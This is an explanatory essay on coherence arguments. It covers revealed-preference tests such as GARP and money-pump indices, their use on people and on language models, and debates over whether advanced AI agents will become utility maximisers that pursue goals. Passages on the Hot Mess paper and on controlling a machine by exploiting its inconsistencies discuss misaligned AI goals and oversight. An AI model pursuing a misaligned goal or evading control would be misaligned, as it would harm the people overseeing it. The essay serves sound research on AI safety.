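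GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how badly a shopper fails it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, describes the index as arguably the most common measure of its kind. To compute it, we count a bundle as affordable only if it would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and we lower e from 1 until the violations disappear. The index is the value of e at that point. The fruit shopper's violation disappears once we shrink each $10 budget to $8, so her index is 0.8.

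We can read this index as a measure of waste. Let the utility of a bundle be its Monday price or its Tuesday price, whichever is lower. Both of her bundles then have a utility of 8, and she couldn't have bought a utility above 8 for $8 on either day. With $10 she could have bought 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ oranges, which have a utility of 10. So she does as well as someone who has this utility function and wastes a fifth of her money, though the function doesn't predict what she will buy.

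Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure the same fault by how much an imaginary trader could gain from it. The trader buys Monday's bundle at Tuesday's prices for $8 and sells it to the shopper at Monday's prices for $10. He makes another $2 by buying Tuesday's bundle at Monday's prices and selling it to her at Tuesday's. He gains $4 of the $20 she spends, so her money pump index is 20%. If the fruit keeps, she loses the $4 even without a trader, because she could have bought the same six apples and six oranges for $16 by buying each day's bundle on the other day.

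A trader can profit even from a shopper whose choices are consistent. Suppose the shopper buys two of each fruit when both cost $1 and, after a pay rise, five of each when both cost $2. The same method would earn the trader $6, but the shopper hasn't contradicted herself, because she couldn't afford the larger bundle before the pay rise. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) therefore distinguishes two notions of a money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximisation. Echenique and colleagues calculate the profit only for chains of purchases that violate GARP.

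The two indices can give conflicting results. Suppose the fruit shopper had bought 8 apples for $16 on Tuesday. She would have overspent by $2 on Monday and $8 on Tuesday. Her efficiency index would still be 0.8, because shrinking Monday's budget to $8 would remove the contradiction, and the index does not include the larger waste on Tuesday. The money pump index adds the two amounts.

Echenique and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which three purchases form a cycle. In one version, the shopper spends 10 cents on each of the first two purchases, and each time the next bundle in the cycle would have cost the same. She spends $1 on the third, although the first bundle would have cost 1 cent. Even a tiny cut in her budgets breaks the two ties, so her efficiency index is 1.

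| Purchases | Efficiency index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) on Monday, (4, 2) on Tuesday | 0.8 | 4/20 = 20% |
| (2, 4) on Monday, (8, 0) on Tuesday | 0.8 | 10/26 ≈ 38% |
| Cycle of three with two exact ties | 1 | 0.99/1.20 ≈ 83% |

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) also warns that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, and gives a condition under which this has probability zero.

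Neither index distinguishes an agent that violates the axioms in few places from one that violates them by small amounts. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, by the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, describes two measures that come closer to counting the places. One finds the largest set of choices that are consistent with one another, and the other counts violations. A shopper who makes one terrible purchase in a hundred may have a low efficiency index even though her other 99 choices are consistent with one another. Small differences in any of these scores may also mean little. The economist Dembo shows that three of the most popular indices, including Afriat's, lack basic statistical properties that are desirable in a measure calculated from noisy data.

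### Household groceries

Echenique and colleagues used supermarket scanner records of the food purchases of 494 households in a large Midwestern city from June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped the purchases into four-week periods, which gave them 26 bundles to compare for each household. About four in five households (396) violated GARP.

The violations were mostly few and small. The median number of contradictory pairs was 2, out of a possible 325 per household. The money pump index was typically about 6%, or $12.80 of the $213 that an average household spent on food each month. Shrinking budgets by less than 3% was usually enough to remove a violation. These figures cover only cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 purchases allow about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles. In a comment on the article, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that computing a household's mean or median money pump index is impractical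 for large data sets.

Some of the violations may come from errors in the data. The researchers knew the shelf prices, but people sometimes paid less with coupons. Echenique and colleagues treated the coupon discounts as random errors and found that errors of this size could explain every violation. They acknowledge that their test is lenient by construction. But even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, the test rejected consistency for only about 5% of the violations.

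They simulated random shoppers by dividing each household's spending among the foods at random, 100 times. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, so random choice produced far fewer contradictions than real people did. Two purchases contradict each other directly only if the household could have afforded each bundle when it bought the other, and the random shoppers rarely bought such pairs. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the agent has preferences at all.

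### Consistency and wealth

Experiments can give people choices that are more likely to expose contradictions. For *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts. A straight line on the screen showed the available combinations, and its slope set how many points in one account a participant gave up for each point in the other. The computer then picked one decision at random, picked one of its two accounts with equal probability, and paid the participant €0.25 for every point in that account.

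The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's violations. In an earlier laboratory experiment with students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though 50 decisions made the test stricter. In the Dutch sample, the index was 3.3 percentage points lower for low-income people than for high-income people, and 5.1 points lower for older people than for younger ones. Echenique and colleagues also found larger violations among older, poorer and less educated households.

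A person can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. Suppose someone always puts every point into the left-hand account, even when she could have 100 points on the right instead of 50 on the left. Her choices fit a utility function that counts only the left-hand account, so her index is 1. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so she gives up an even chance of 100 points for an even chance of 50. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's choices, with the accounts swapped, and calculated the index for all 50 choices together. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

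Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of the person who managed the household's finances and controlling for income, education, occupation, family structure and other factors. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. The estimate changed little when they added further controls, which is some evidence that the correlation isn't just due to consistent people having higher incomes or different tastes. They conclude that the experiment measures a general ability to make good decisions. That ability could make people both more consistent and richer, so the correlation doesn't show that inconsistency itself makes people poorer.

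### Which axioms the scores test

Choi and colleagues point out that GARP requires only a complete and transitive ranking. GARP tests these two axioms together, so a violation doesn't show which one failed. The fruit shopper may have circular preferences, or she may have preferential gaps between (2, 4) and (4, 3) and between (4, 2) and (3, 4). If she has these gaps, she didn't act against any preference on either day. Her index is 0.8 either way, because the calculation assumes she liked each bundle she chose at least as much as every alternative.

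Passing the test doesn't establish completeness either. An agent whose incomplete preferences are represented by a set of utility functions can follow one of them throughout, and its choices will then satisfy GARP. The Dutch participants had to choose a point on each line, and the software didn't let them answer that they couldn't compare two points.

The scores are even less informative about the other two von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Both concern how preferences respond to changing probabilities, but the grocery data contain no lotteries, and the Dutch accounts always had an even chance of paying out. Choi and colleagues add that GARP doesn't imply Savage's axioms. In their data, many people's choices fit a theory of disappointment aversion by the economist Faruk Gul, who weakened independence to allow for choices like those in Allais's puzzle. Someone who follows Gul's theory exactly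 has an efficiency index of 1 but doesn't maximise expected utility. The money pump index has the same limits because it uses the same violations.

### Whether inconsistency costs people anything

Both indices measure what an agent could lose. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence had actually made anyone poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, but none showed anyone being repeatedly exploited through a cycle of three or more options.

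They had slightly more success with preference reversals, in which people's choices conflict with the prices they state. For example, someone may choose a lottery with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but price the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the second lottery for $5, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3. She has no lottery and is $2 poorer.

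Of 1,036 articles on such reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether people lost money in this way. In one experiment, a third of the choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after the ninth. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants had stopped making reversals after three rounds. In a third, the cost of each reversal fell by 39%, but the number of reversals, already low, did not fall. So people can lose money through inconsistency, but they mostly learn to stop when somebody exploits them. This fits Omohundro's claim that outside pressure removes only the irrationalities that someone is currently exploiting.

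Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of harmful incoherence. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved closer study. It was an experiment in which people placed bets that broke the rules of probability, but the money was hypothetical. Arkes and colleagues caution that this lack of examples is not evidence that incoherence is harmless. Many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, and others may have found no harm and been unable to publish the result.

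A few studies suggest that more coherent people are not always more successful. In one study of 125 academics, almost all economists, the consistency of participants' estimates about prostate cancer screening had zero correlation with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist held the least accurate beliefs. In another, with more than 800 participants, those who violated expected-utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't. Each result comes from a single study, and the second depends on which tasks the experimenters chose.

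Choices can also look inconsistent when the observer describes the options too narrowly. Arkes and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. If we record only whether he took an apple, adding a second apple seems to reverse his preference. He is following the same rule both times, which is never to take the last apple.

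### Giving the tests to language models

Researchers can give a language model the same budget problems they give people, as *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) did with OpenAI's GPT. It used 25 decisions in each domain, as many as Choi and colleagues gave their participants, and calculated Afriat's index for each domain. Its scores are out of date because OpenAI has replaced that generation of models several times, but researchers can use the method on any model that will answer the questions.

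In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected models' stated preferences across diverse scenarios and tested whether a consistent utility function fitted them. They also tested whether the utility a model assigned to a lottery matched the lottery's expected utility. They report that more capable models appear to have more coherent values, and argue that such values emerge without developers putting them there.

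If one utility function fits a model's choices between pairs of options, the choices are close to transitive. The test with lotteries goes further than GARP because it measures how the model responds to changes in probability. But neither test establishes completeness if the model must always pick an option, for the same reason that people's forced choices don't.

Averaging over repeated answers doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If researchers present every pair in both orders and average the results, each option wins half of its comparisons. A utility function that gives every option the same value then fits perfectly, so the model passes the test, as the random shoppers did, without having any preferences among the options.

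Thornley's test of improving one option can detect gaps even when the model has to choose. Suppose a model picks the Fabergé egg over the wedding album in 50 of 100 trials, and the egg plus $1,000 over the egg alone in 99 of 100. If it found the egg and the album equally good and the variation in its answers were noise, it should also pick the egg plus $1,000 over the album in about 99 trials. If it picks the egg plus $1,000 in only about 50, it probably has a gap. A researcher who fits one utility function to all the answers at once would see only a slightly worse fit.

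The wording of the questions raises a similar difficulty. Hundreds of psychology studies have shown that people answer differently when the same outcomes are described as gains rather than losses, and a model's stated preferences could shift too. A model can be consistent within each wording but inconsistent across them. For example, if it buys (2, 4) at Monday's prices under one wording and (4, 2) at Tuesday's prices under another, its index is 1 for each wording but 0.8 for the two together. So researchers should vary the wording and calculate the index for the combined answers, much as Choi and colleagues combined each participant's choices with their mirror image. *Utility Engineering* would support a claim about a model's values more strongly if the same utilities reappeared under many wordings.

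*Revealed Rationality* (August 2026) develops these tests into a way to evaluate models without an answer key. It uses a theorem by de Finetti to check whether a model's probabilities are coherent, and Afriat's theorem to check whether its choices are. It also proposes using the results as a regulariser, an extra term in training that favours some solutions over others. GARP checks consistency within a single context, and *Revealed Rationality* argues that testing across many contexts makes the regulariser stronger.

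Evaluating models without an answer key is useful when nobody knows the right answers, but it can give a good score to a model that is confidently wrong. In an example from Arkes and colleagues, someone who is 99% sure that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does would pass a coherence check.

### Errors that vary from run to run

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use the word "incoherence" for something quite different. To find out whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, they run a model on the same task many times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake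 and 1 if its average answer is right.

For example, suppose a multiple-choice question has the correct answer A, and a model sometimes answers B instead. With squared error, the two parts are:

| How often the model answers A | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% of the time | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, because its few mistakes depart from what it usually does. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can make fewer errors while a larger share of them comes from variance. Their main results use a logarithmic score instead of squared error, but they report similar patterns with both.

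This measure doesn't test any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A model that always chooses vanilla over strawberry, strawberry over chocolate and chocolate over vanilla has circular preferences but no variance. Conversely, the agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to choose at random between short and long games vary from run to run, but an agent with preferential gaps can vary in this way without violating transitivity. Bias also depends on a target that the researchers supply, such as the correct answer, whereas an agent can want anything and still satisfy the axioms.

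Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 (Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models), usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

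As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

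Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. For the model in the table that is right half the time, averaging ten answers would cut variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues caution that averaging is often impractical for a model acting in the world, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

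They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That inference goes well beyond the measurements. They believe that none of their tasks had a badly specified training objective, so the tasks provide little evidence of how a model behaves after training towards the wrong goal. They acknowledge that with such training, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately.

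Critics objected to the vocabulary as well as the conclusion. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argued that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity switch between that definition and the ordinary meaning. One of the paper's authors largely accepted this in the comments. He wrote that "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. He named two other notions that the paper hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run resemble one another. He also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and said the team planned to revise it.

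The second of those notions matters most for judging whether a model has goals. A model might choose a different wrong plan on each run and then carry it out with great persistence. Its error-incoherence would be high because its errors would vary from run to run, but within each run it would look like an agent pursuing a goal.

Other critics accepted the definition but questioned what the experiments show. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models tested, and so can't support a conclusion about them. The arithmetic in the table above makes this worry reasonable, since a ratio can change because of how we define it. But the arithmetic can't explain every result in the hot mess paper, because longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence even where accuracy was about the same. *The hot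 mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* grants that the finding is important but argues that a single score combines failures with different causes, which need different remedies.

The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey's questions added another meaning of coherence, because they covered both how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A large company may pursue hundreds of loosely related projects that don't damage one another. It would rate as incoherent in the first sense and coherent in the second, so we can't tell from a single ranking which sense people had in mind.

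## Judging claims that agents will become more coherent

A defender of the coherence argument can accept that no theorem applies exactly to any real agent, and that people and language models are often inconsistent, but still expect the conclusion to nearly hold. They can argue that agents are under pressure to become more coherent, so very capable ones will end up close to maximising expected utility. To judge this causal claim, we need to know where the pressure comes from, whether it is strong enough to matter, and what "more coherent" means for a real agent.

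### Pressure that rules nothing out

Grace developed her version of this position in reply to Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else. Shah argued that since coherence doesn't rule out even this behaviour, it can't by itself show that advanced machines will pursue goals in the ordinary sense.

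Grace answered that coherence only has to change the probabilities of behaviours, not rule any out, and that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually prefers and believes, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits. Suppose a shopping assistant agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for the basic membership plus classes she can't attend. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals, but if it wants to save her money and merely weighs money differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

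Grace compares such agents to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to settle their conflict eventually and drive off.

Grace also expects agents to stay recognisable as they reform. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting red squares or valuing the exact sequence of trades it makes. Settling on a price reduces waste, so the agent pursues its existing goals more effectively. Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses about a wide range of reforms, and grants that a designer could deliberately build a coherent machine that only twitches.

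In the discussion that followed, Shah accepted that the argument works for an agent that already cares about reasonably simple things. He objected to inferring that a machine cares about something because it is superintelligent, since no principle of rationality supports that inference. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything. He and Grace eventually agreed that coherence arguments can explain how an agent goes from weakly having goals to strongly having them, but neither knew how strong the effect was.

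There is little evidence about how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that people still violate the axioms in Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. That suggests the pressure on them is weak, though computers have quickly acquired abilities that took people just as long to evolve. People may also have faced pressure toward incoherence, since a social animal can benefit from hypocrisy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page written mainly by Grace, concludes that the pressure exists but may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

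### What each source of pressure requires

An inconsistent agent might make itself more coherent, its makers might do so, or more coherent rivals might displace it. Grace focuses on the first possibility and expects the other two to be similar, but they depend on different facts.

AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, the possibility of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Detection can take a lot of computation because preferences that form a circle may each look reasonable. An agent with strict preferences among 1,000 options has to check all 499,500 pairs to be certain that they contain no circle. If a circle costs the agent $2 a year and finding it would take $100 of computing, the search would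 take 50 years to pay for itself. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* adds that an agent can't rank an option by its effects if it doesn't know what the option will lead to.

Training can push an agent towards coherence without the agent noticing its inconsistency, but only if the training penalises that inconsistency. It may instead push the agent towards its makers' preferences. In one of Grace's examples, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and her machine then buys her one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The machine's preferences may be coherent, but she still has a reason to change them, because she and the machine could have done better together.

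Wentworth used to argue that developers will train machines to use resources efficiently, because developers care about resources and can easily measure their use. A commenter replied that a machine can rank resources broadly as its makers would like, but with gaps, and still be nothing like a maximiser of those resources. DragonGod's *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) calls for direct evidence on which environments and training objectives select for coherence, and on whether systems become more coherent with longer training or greater size. *Utility Engineering* reports such a trend in language models' stated preferences, though tests that force a choice can't show that a model's preferences have no gaps.

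Competition removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency loses the agent more than its other advantages are worth. A delivery firm that loses 1% of its revenue through inconsistent pricing can still drive out a consistent rival whose costs are 10% higher. Competition is also slow when the inconsistency seldom affects results, because a consistent rival then seldom gains from its consistency.

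Agents face more pressure to become coherent when rivals look for inconsistencies to exploit. According to *Agency and Coherence*, an incoherent agent surrounded by lifeless matter falls into traps only by chance, but coherent agents will treat it as a source of resources. So the pressure should grow as coherent agents become more common. But developers mostly train models without other agents around, so the models face less pressure to become coherent than they would among agents trying to exploit them.

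Even a persistent exploiter may not make an agent coherent in general. A commenter on Grace's essay pointed out that a creature can adopt an easy workaround against one money pump, which relieves the pressure to fix the underlying preferences. Likewise, the people who stopped losing money in the preference-reversal experiments may have learned only to refuse one type of trade.

An agent could also build a more coherent successor without changing its own preferences. One participant in the discussion of *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argued that this makes the stability of the first agent's preferences nearly irrelevant to the danger, since people are inconsistent too and are designing new kinds of machine. The builder must know how to give a machine a fixed goal, though. DragonGod replied that developers can't yet do this for sophisticated systems, because they produce these systems by a search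 process such as training and don't design their goals directly.

### Why reform should favour coherence

Grace doubts that an incoherent creature should, by its own preferences, want to become coherent. Suppose a customer prefers pizza B to A, C to B, and A to C, and pays a little for each swap. After three swaps he has the pizza he started with and less money, but by his own preferences each swap was an improvement worth its price. Grace asks why he should reform because of the lost money and ignore the improvements.

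Grace's example of the apple worth both $1 and $2 makes this harder. If a small inconsistency leaves an agent implicitly indifferent among everything it can trade, the agent can find as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent. Yet her impression is that people become more coherent with time, and she wanted an explanation of why minds very unlike ours would too.

One commenter answered with an example about plates. Someone has won a prize and can choose:

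- *A.* Five lovely plates.
- *B.* Five lovely plates and ten ugly ones.
- *C.* Five plates that are merely OK.

She picks B over A because it includes more plates, C over B because its average quality is higher, and A over C for the same reason. Her preferences are circular because she can't hold a whole future in her mind, and each comparison draws her attention to a different aspect of the plates. Suppose she starts with A and pays 25 cents for each swap. After three swaps she has A again and is 75 cents poorer. The commenter expects her to compare her position with where she was three steps earlier, notice that she is worse off in every respect, and stop. She will gradually acquire habits of spotting when her preferences work against one another, because those habits help satisfy all her preferences at once.

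This is a good answer to Grace's question about which description to prefer. The chain of swaps relies on comparisons in which one option is better in quantity and the other in quality, whereas A minus 75 cents has no advantage over A. But the answer applies only to agents that remember where they started and care about where they end up. As the commenter said, a customer who enjoys making the waiter change his pizza for hours hasn't lost anything he cares about.

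The answer also gives the winner of the plates a reason to stop swapping, but no way to choose which preference to change. She could keep all three preferences and refuse to keep trading in a circle. The commenter's example is therefore much stronger evidence that thoughtful agents will avoid obvious waste than that they will acquire a utility function.

Another participant thought the question too abstract, since a rock has no reason to become coherent. On this view, creatures tend towards coherence because they evolved, and those that oscillate endlessly waste energy or lose out to others. This explanation avoids Grace's puzzle, because selection can favour a change that a creature has no reason to make given its own preferences. However, it applies only where inconsistency reduces an agent's chances of survival.

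A reply to *Is "Strong Coherence" Anti-Natural?* argues that parts of a mind that work together achieve their purpose more efficiently than the other parts can obstruct them, so once an agent contains a seed of coherence, it tends to win over the rest. This assumes that the purpose is achievable, and the outcome also depends on how the other parts respond. In a separate discussion, a commenter suggested that parts with long-term aims might be unfriendly to the others and provoke them into forming alliances against them, or that the environment might reward only short-term behaviour.

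### A theorem about distant goals

The toy theorem that Wentworth posted in 2024 assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, that each action has one certain result, and that only the final state has value. It doesn't need traders or exploiters.

Suppose a building has two prize rooms, A and B, and the agent can reach either room from the front door or from the side door. It always goes to A from the front and to B from the side. If it is doing as well as it can, the first choice implies that A is worth at least as much as B, and the second implies that B is worth at least as much as A. So the rooms are equally valuable. If there are no other rooms, the agent does equally well whatever it does.

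Wentworth calls a conflict like this an inconsistent revealed preference. He proves that if a policy's conflicts link all the final states, directly or in a chain, then the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value, and that this is true of no other policies. The proof works backwards. An earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it, so a conflict between two intermediate states implies a conflict between the final states they lead to.

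The theorem also extends to nearly optimal agents. If the agent always gets within ε of the best value available, the two rooms can differ in value by at most ε. In a larger building with a chain of twenty conflicts, the first and last rooms could differ by up to 20ε. So this is an approximate theorem, but it covers agents that perform nearly optimally, not agents that nearly satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

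Still, the theorem rules out very little. Suppose an agent in a building with a hundred rooms always takes the hundredth room when it can, but chooses inconsistently among the other ninety-nine. Its policy is optimal for values that rate the hundredth room highest and the others equally.

The theorem also can't represent preferential gaps. Suppose an agent sometimes picks the wedding album and sometimes the Fabergé egg, and also wavers between the album and the egg plus a dollar. The theorem implies that all three have the same value, even if the agent always picks the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone. Wentworth accepts that coherence concerns revealed preferences, which are those an agent's choices display. Grace's reply to Shah relied on preferences inside the agent that its behaviour may not reveal. Anyone who uses both arguments should therefore say which preferences are supposed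 to become coherent.

Wentworth considers the lack of uncertainty the proof's most important omission. The proof can accommodate actions with slightly random results, but it fails if the agent can't see the whole state. It also doesn't derive the agent's credences, as an ideal version would. The proof needs the assumption that nothing has value before the end. If earlier moments could have any value, every policy would be optimal for some set of values, because we could reward each action the agent takes. Wentworth concludes that coherence has interesting implications only when an agent acts now to influence something far in the future.

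One commenter objected that the theorem assumes values over outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually start from preferences and have to derive the values. Because of this assumption, the proof doesn't need money pumps, which other arguments use to derive the values. Wentworth replied that the theorem complements his separate argument that optimising any part of the world amounts to maximising a utility function over it.

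Other commenters noticed, and Wentworth agreed, that the theorem is trivial if different routes never lead to the same place. If the building keeps a permanent record of which door the agent used, "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are different final states, and the agent's choices no longer conflict. The commenter who stated this condition considered it a technicality, because real agents can usually reach the same result in several ways. For example, an agent that cares only about what a ledger contains in 2050 can do whatever it likes for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it.

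If a system makes and carries out long-term plans that strongly affect distant parts of the world, Wentworth expects it to behave approximately as if it were maximising a utility function over those parts. Whether people will build such systems is a separate question. The commenter who objected to the assumed values added that a machine can plan for the long term and prefer having more of a resource without single-mindedly maximising it.

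### What a real agent would have to maximise

Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) raised the underlying difficulty. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences over hypothetical, mutually exclusive options at a single moment. The prediction about advanced machines concerns their observable behaviour over time, so it needs a different definition of coherence, and Ngo tried two.

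If the options are complete histories of the universe, no behaviour is incoherent. For example, a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco may prefer histories in which she makes that trip.

Suppose instead that the options are states of the world at a single instant. The traveller now seems to have wasted $150, but this definition excludes some ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, and there may be no single moment at which the state of the world determines whether she has succeeded. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because she is older and has new memories. We can call her incoherent only if we decide that these differences don't matter, and no theorem requires an agent to agree.

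Ngo has since lost confidence in the two definitions, though he stands by the broad argument. In 2021 he raised a related objection against Grace, comparing expected utility to health points in computer games, where characters die when their points run out. Someone could prove theorems about the value of health points, and real people do die when they take too much damage, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible would understand livers less well. Ngo thinks that expected utility is a similarly poor guide to how a mind works. His objection to the claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become expected-utility maximisers was that neither he nor anyone else knew what it meant, rather than that it was false.

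He also noticed that Grace's appeal to internal preferences still depends on behaviour. She suggests that part of an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Finding such preferences means interpreting what the agent does, which raises Shah's problem again, since many interpretations fit. Another reader defended the analogy from the other side, arguing that a proof that the best way to sort casualties uses health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a proof would be valuable if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first.

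His objection is stronger against the claim that agents will approach exact utility maximisation than against the claim that they will waste less. If we know that the owner wants to save money, we can check whether her shopping assistant wastes less by seeing whether it stops buying classes she can't attend. We don't need to know what the assistant's utility function would be.

### Whether coherence comes in degrees

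Agents can become more coherent only if coherence comes in degrees. The post *What do people mean when they say that something will become more…* (2025) tests several possible scales for how close an agent is to maximising utility.

| Proposed scale | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Simplicity of the agent's utility function | Wanting the most valuable coins is no more or less rational than wanting the largest |
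| Number of axioms satisfied | There are only four |
| Resources lost by violating the axioms | Any loss can count as the price of something the agent wanted |
| Consistency of preferences over time | A chess program that looks up every move in a table would pass |
| Robustness to tiny changes in the situation | Someone has to decide which changes are unimportant |

The post's answer combines the last two, which excludes preferences that vary with the clock or with trivial details. A commenter objected that changing preferences are part of ordinary life. No one is exploiting people when they buy food hungry but not full, or when they take the train to work in the morning and home in the evening.

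The second difficulty in the table is less serious than it looks, because Chambers and Echenique's ε and the graded Dutch books both measure the size of a violation, though on different scales.

The same question came up in a LessWrong discussion of how far reflection would change people's values. One participant treated coherence as a sliding scale. Another replied that the yes-or-no notion was mathematically clear but the scale was much more confusing. A third proposed defining coherence relative to an observer. Under this definition, a system is at least as coherent as you are if you can't find any series of dealings that would extract resources from it.

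The yes-or-no notion is clear once we have said what the preferences are about, but it can't express the fallback position. It puts an agent with one narrow gap in the same category as an agent with circular preferences about everything, and an agent that removes all but one of its inconsistencies still counts as incoherent. There may also be more than one yes-or-no notion. *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025), an article in the *Philosophical Review*, rejects the common assumption that attitudes are coherent whenever they aren't incoherent, and argues that coherent attitudes must support each other. A belief that Paris is in France and a wish for a new hat don't conflict, but they don't support each other either, so on this view they aren't coherent.

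The observer-relative definition matches Yudkowsky's prediction that strong optimisation will remove the violations that humans could predict. It also has a formal counterpart for beliefs in *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, where the bookmaker knows no more logic than the agent. If neither has calculated the thousandth digit of π, an agent that gives each possible digit a credence of 0.1 is safe, because the bookmaker doesn't know which bets are certain to win. When a calculation rules out a digit, the agent has to lower its credence in that digit to zero.

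But the definition classes some very simple systems as highly coherent. Drivers can't money-pump a parking meter that takes coins and prints tickets, so the meter would be at least as coherent as any driver who uses it. The definition can also rank agents in a circle. Suppose Ann can exploit only Bob, Bob only Carl, and Carl only Ann. Bob can't exploit Ann, so Ann is at least as coherent as Bob. By the same reasoning, Bob is at least as coherent as Carl, and Carl as Ann. If "at least as coherent" is transitive, all three are equally coherent, though each is vulnerable to one of the others.

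A system's coherence can also change when only the observer has learned something. One commenter on *What do people mean when they say that something will become more…* similarly proposed that an entity is irrational to the extent that our model of it needs exceptions. His example was a set of programs that play Go at a superhuman level but treat certain cyclic patterns as unbeatable. To someone who doesn't know about the patterns, such a program looks like a nearly perfect maximiser of wins. Someone who discovers them can beat the program, although it hasn't changed.

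This dependence on the observer is appropriate if we want to know whether people could control a machine by exploiting its inconsistencies. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy can have preferential gaps that nobody can exploit, so failing to find an exploit doesn't show that a machine is close to having a utility function.

### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

The fallback position also assumes that agents will become more coherent as they become more capable. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter doubted this because people pursue capability and coherence in such different ways. People try to earn money, make powerful friends and study useful subjects to increase their power to act, whereas to become more coherent they go on long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted, or try very different ways of living to see what they like. Some people spend their whole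 lives seeking inner consistency and accomplish little else.

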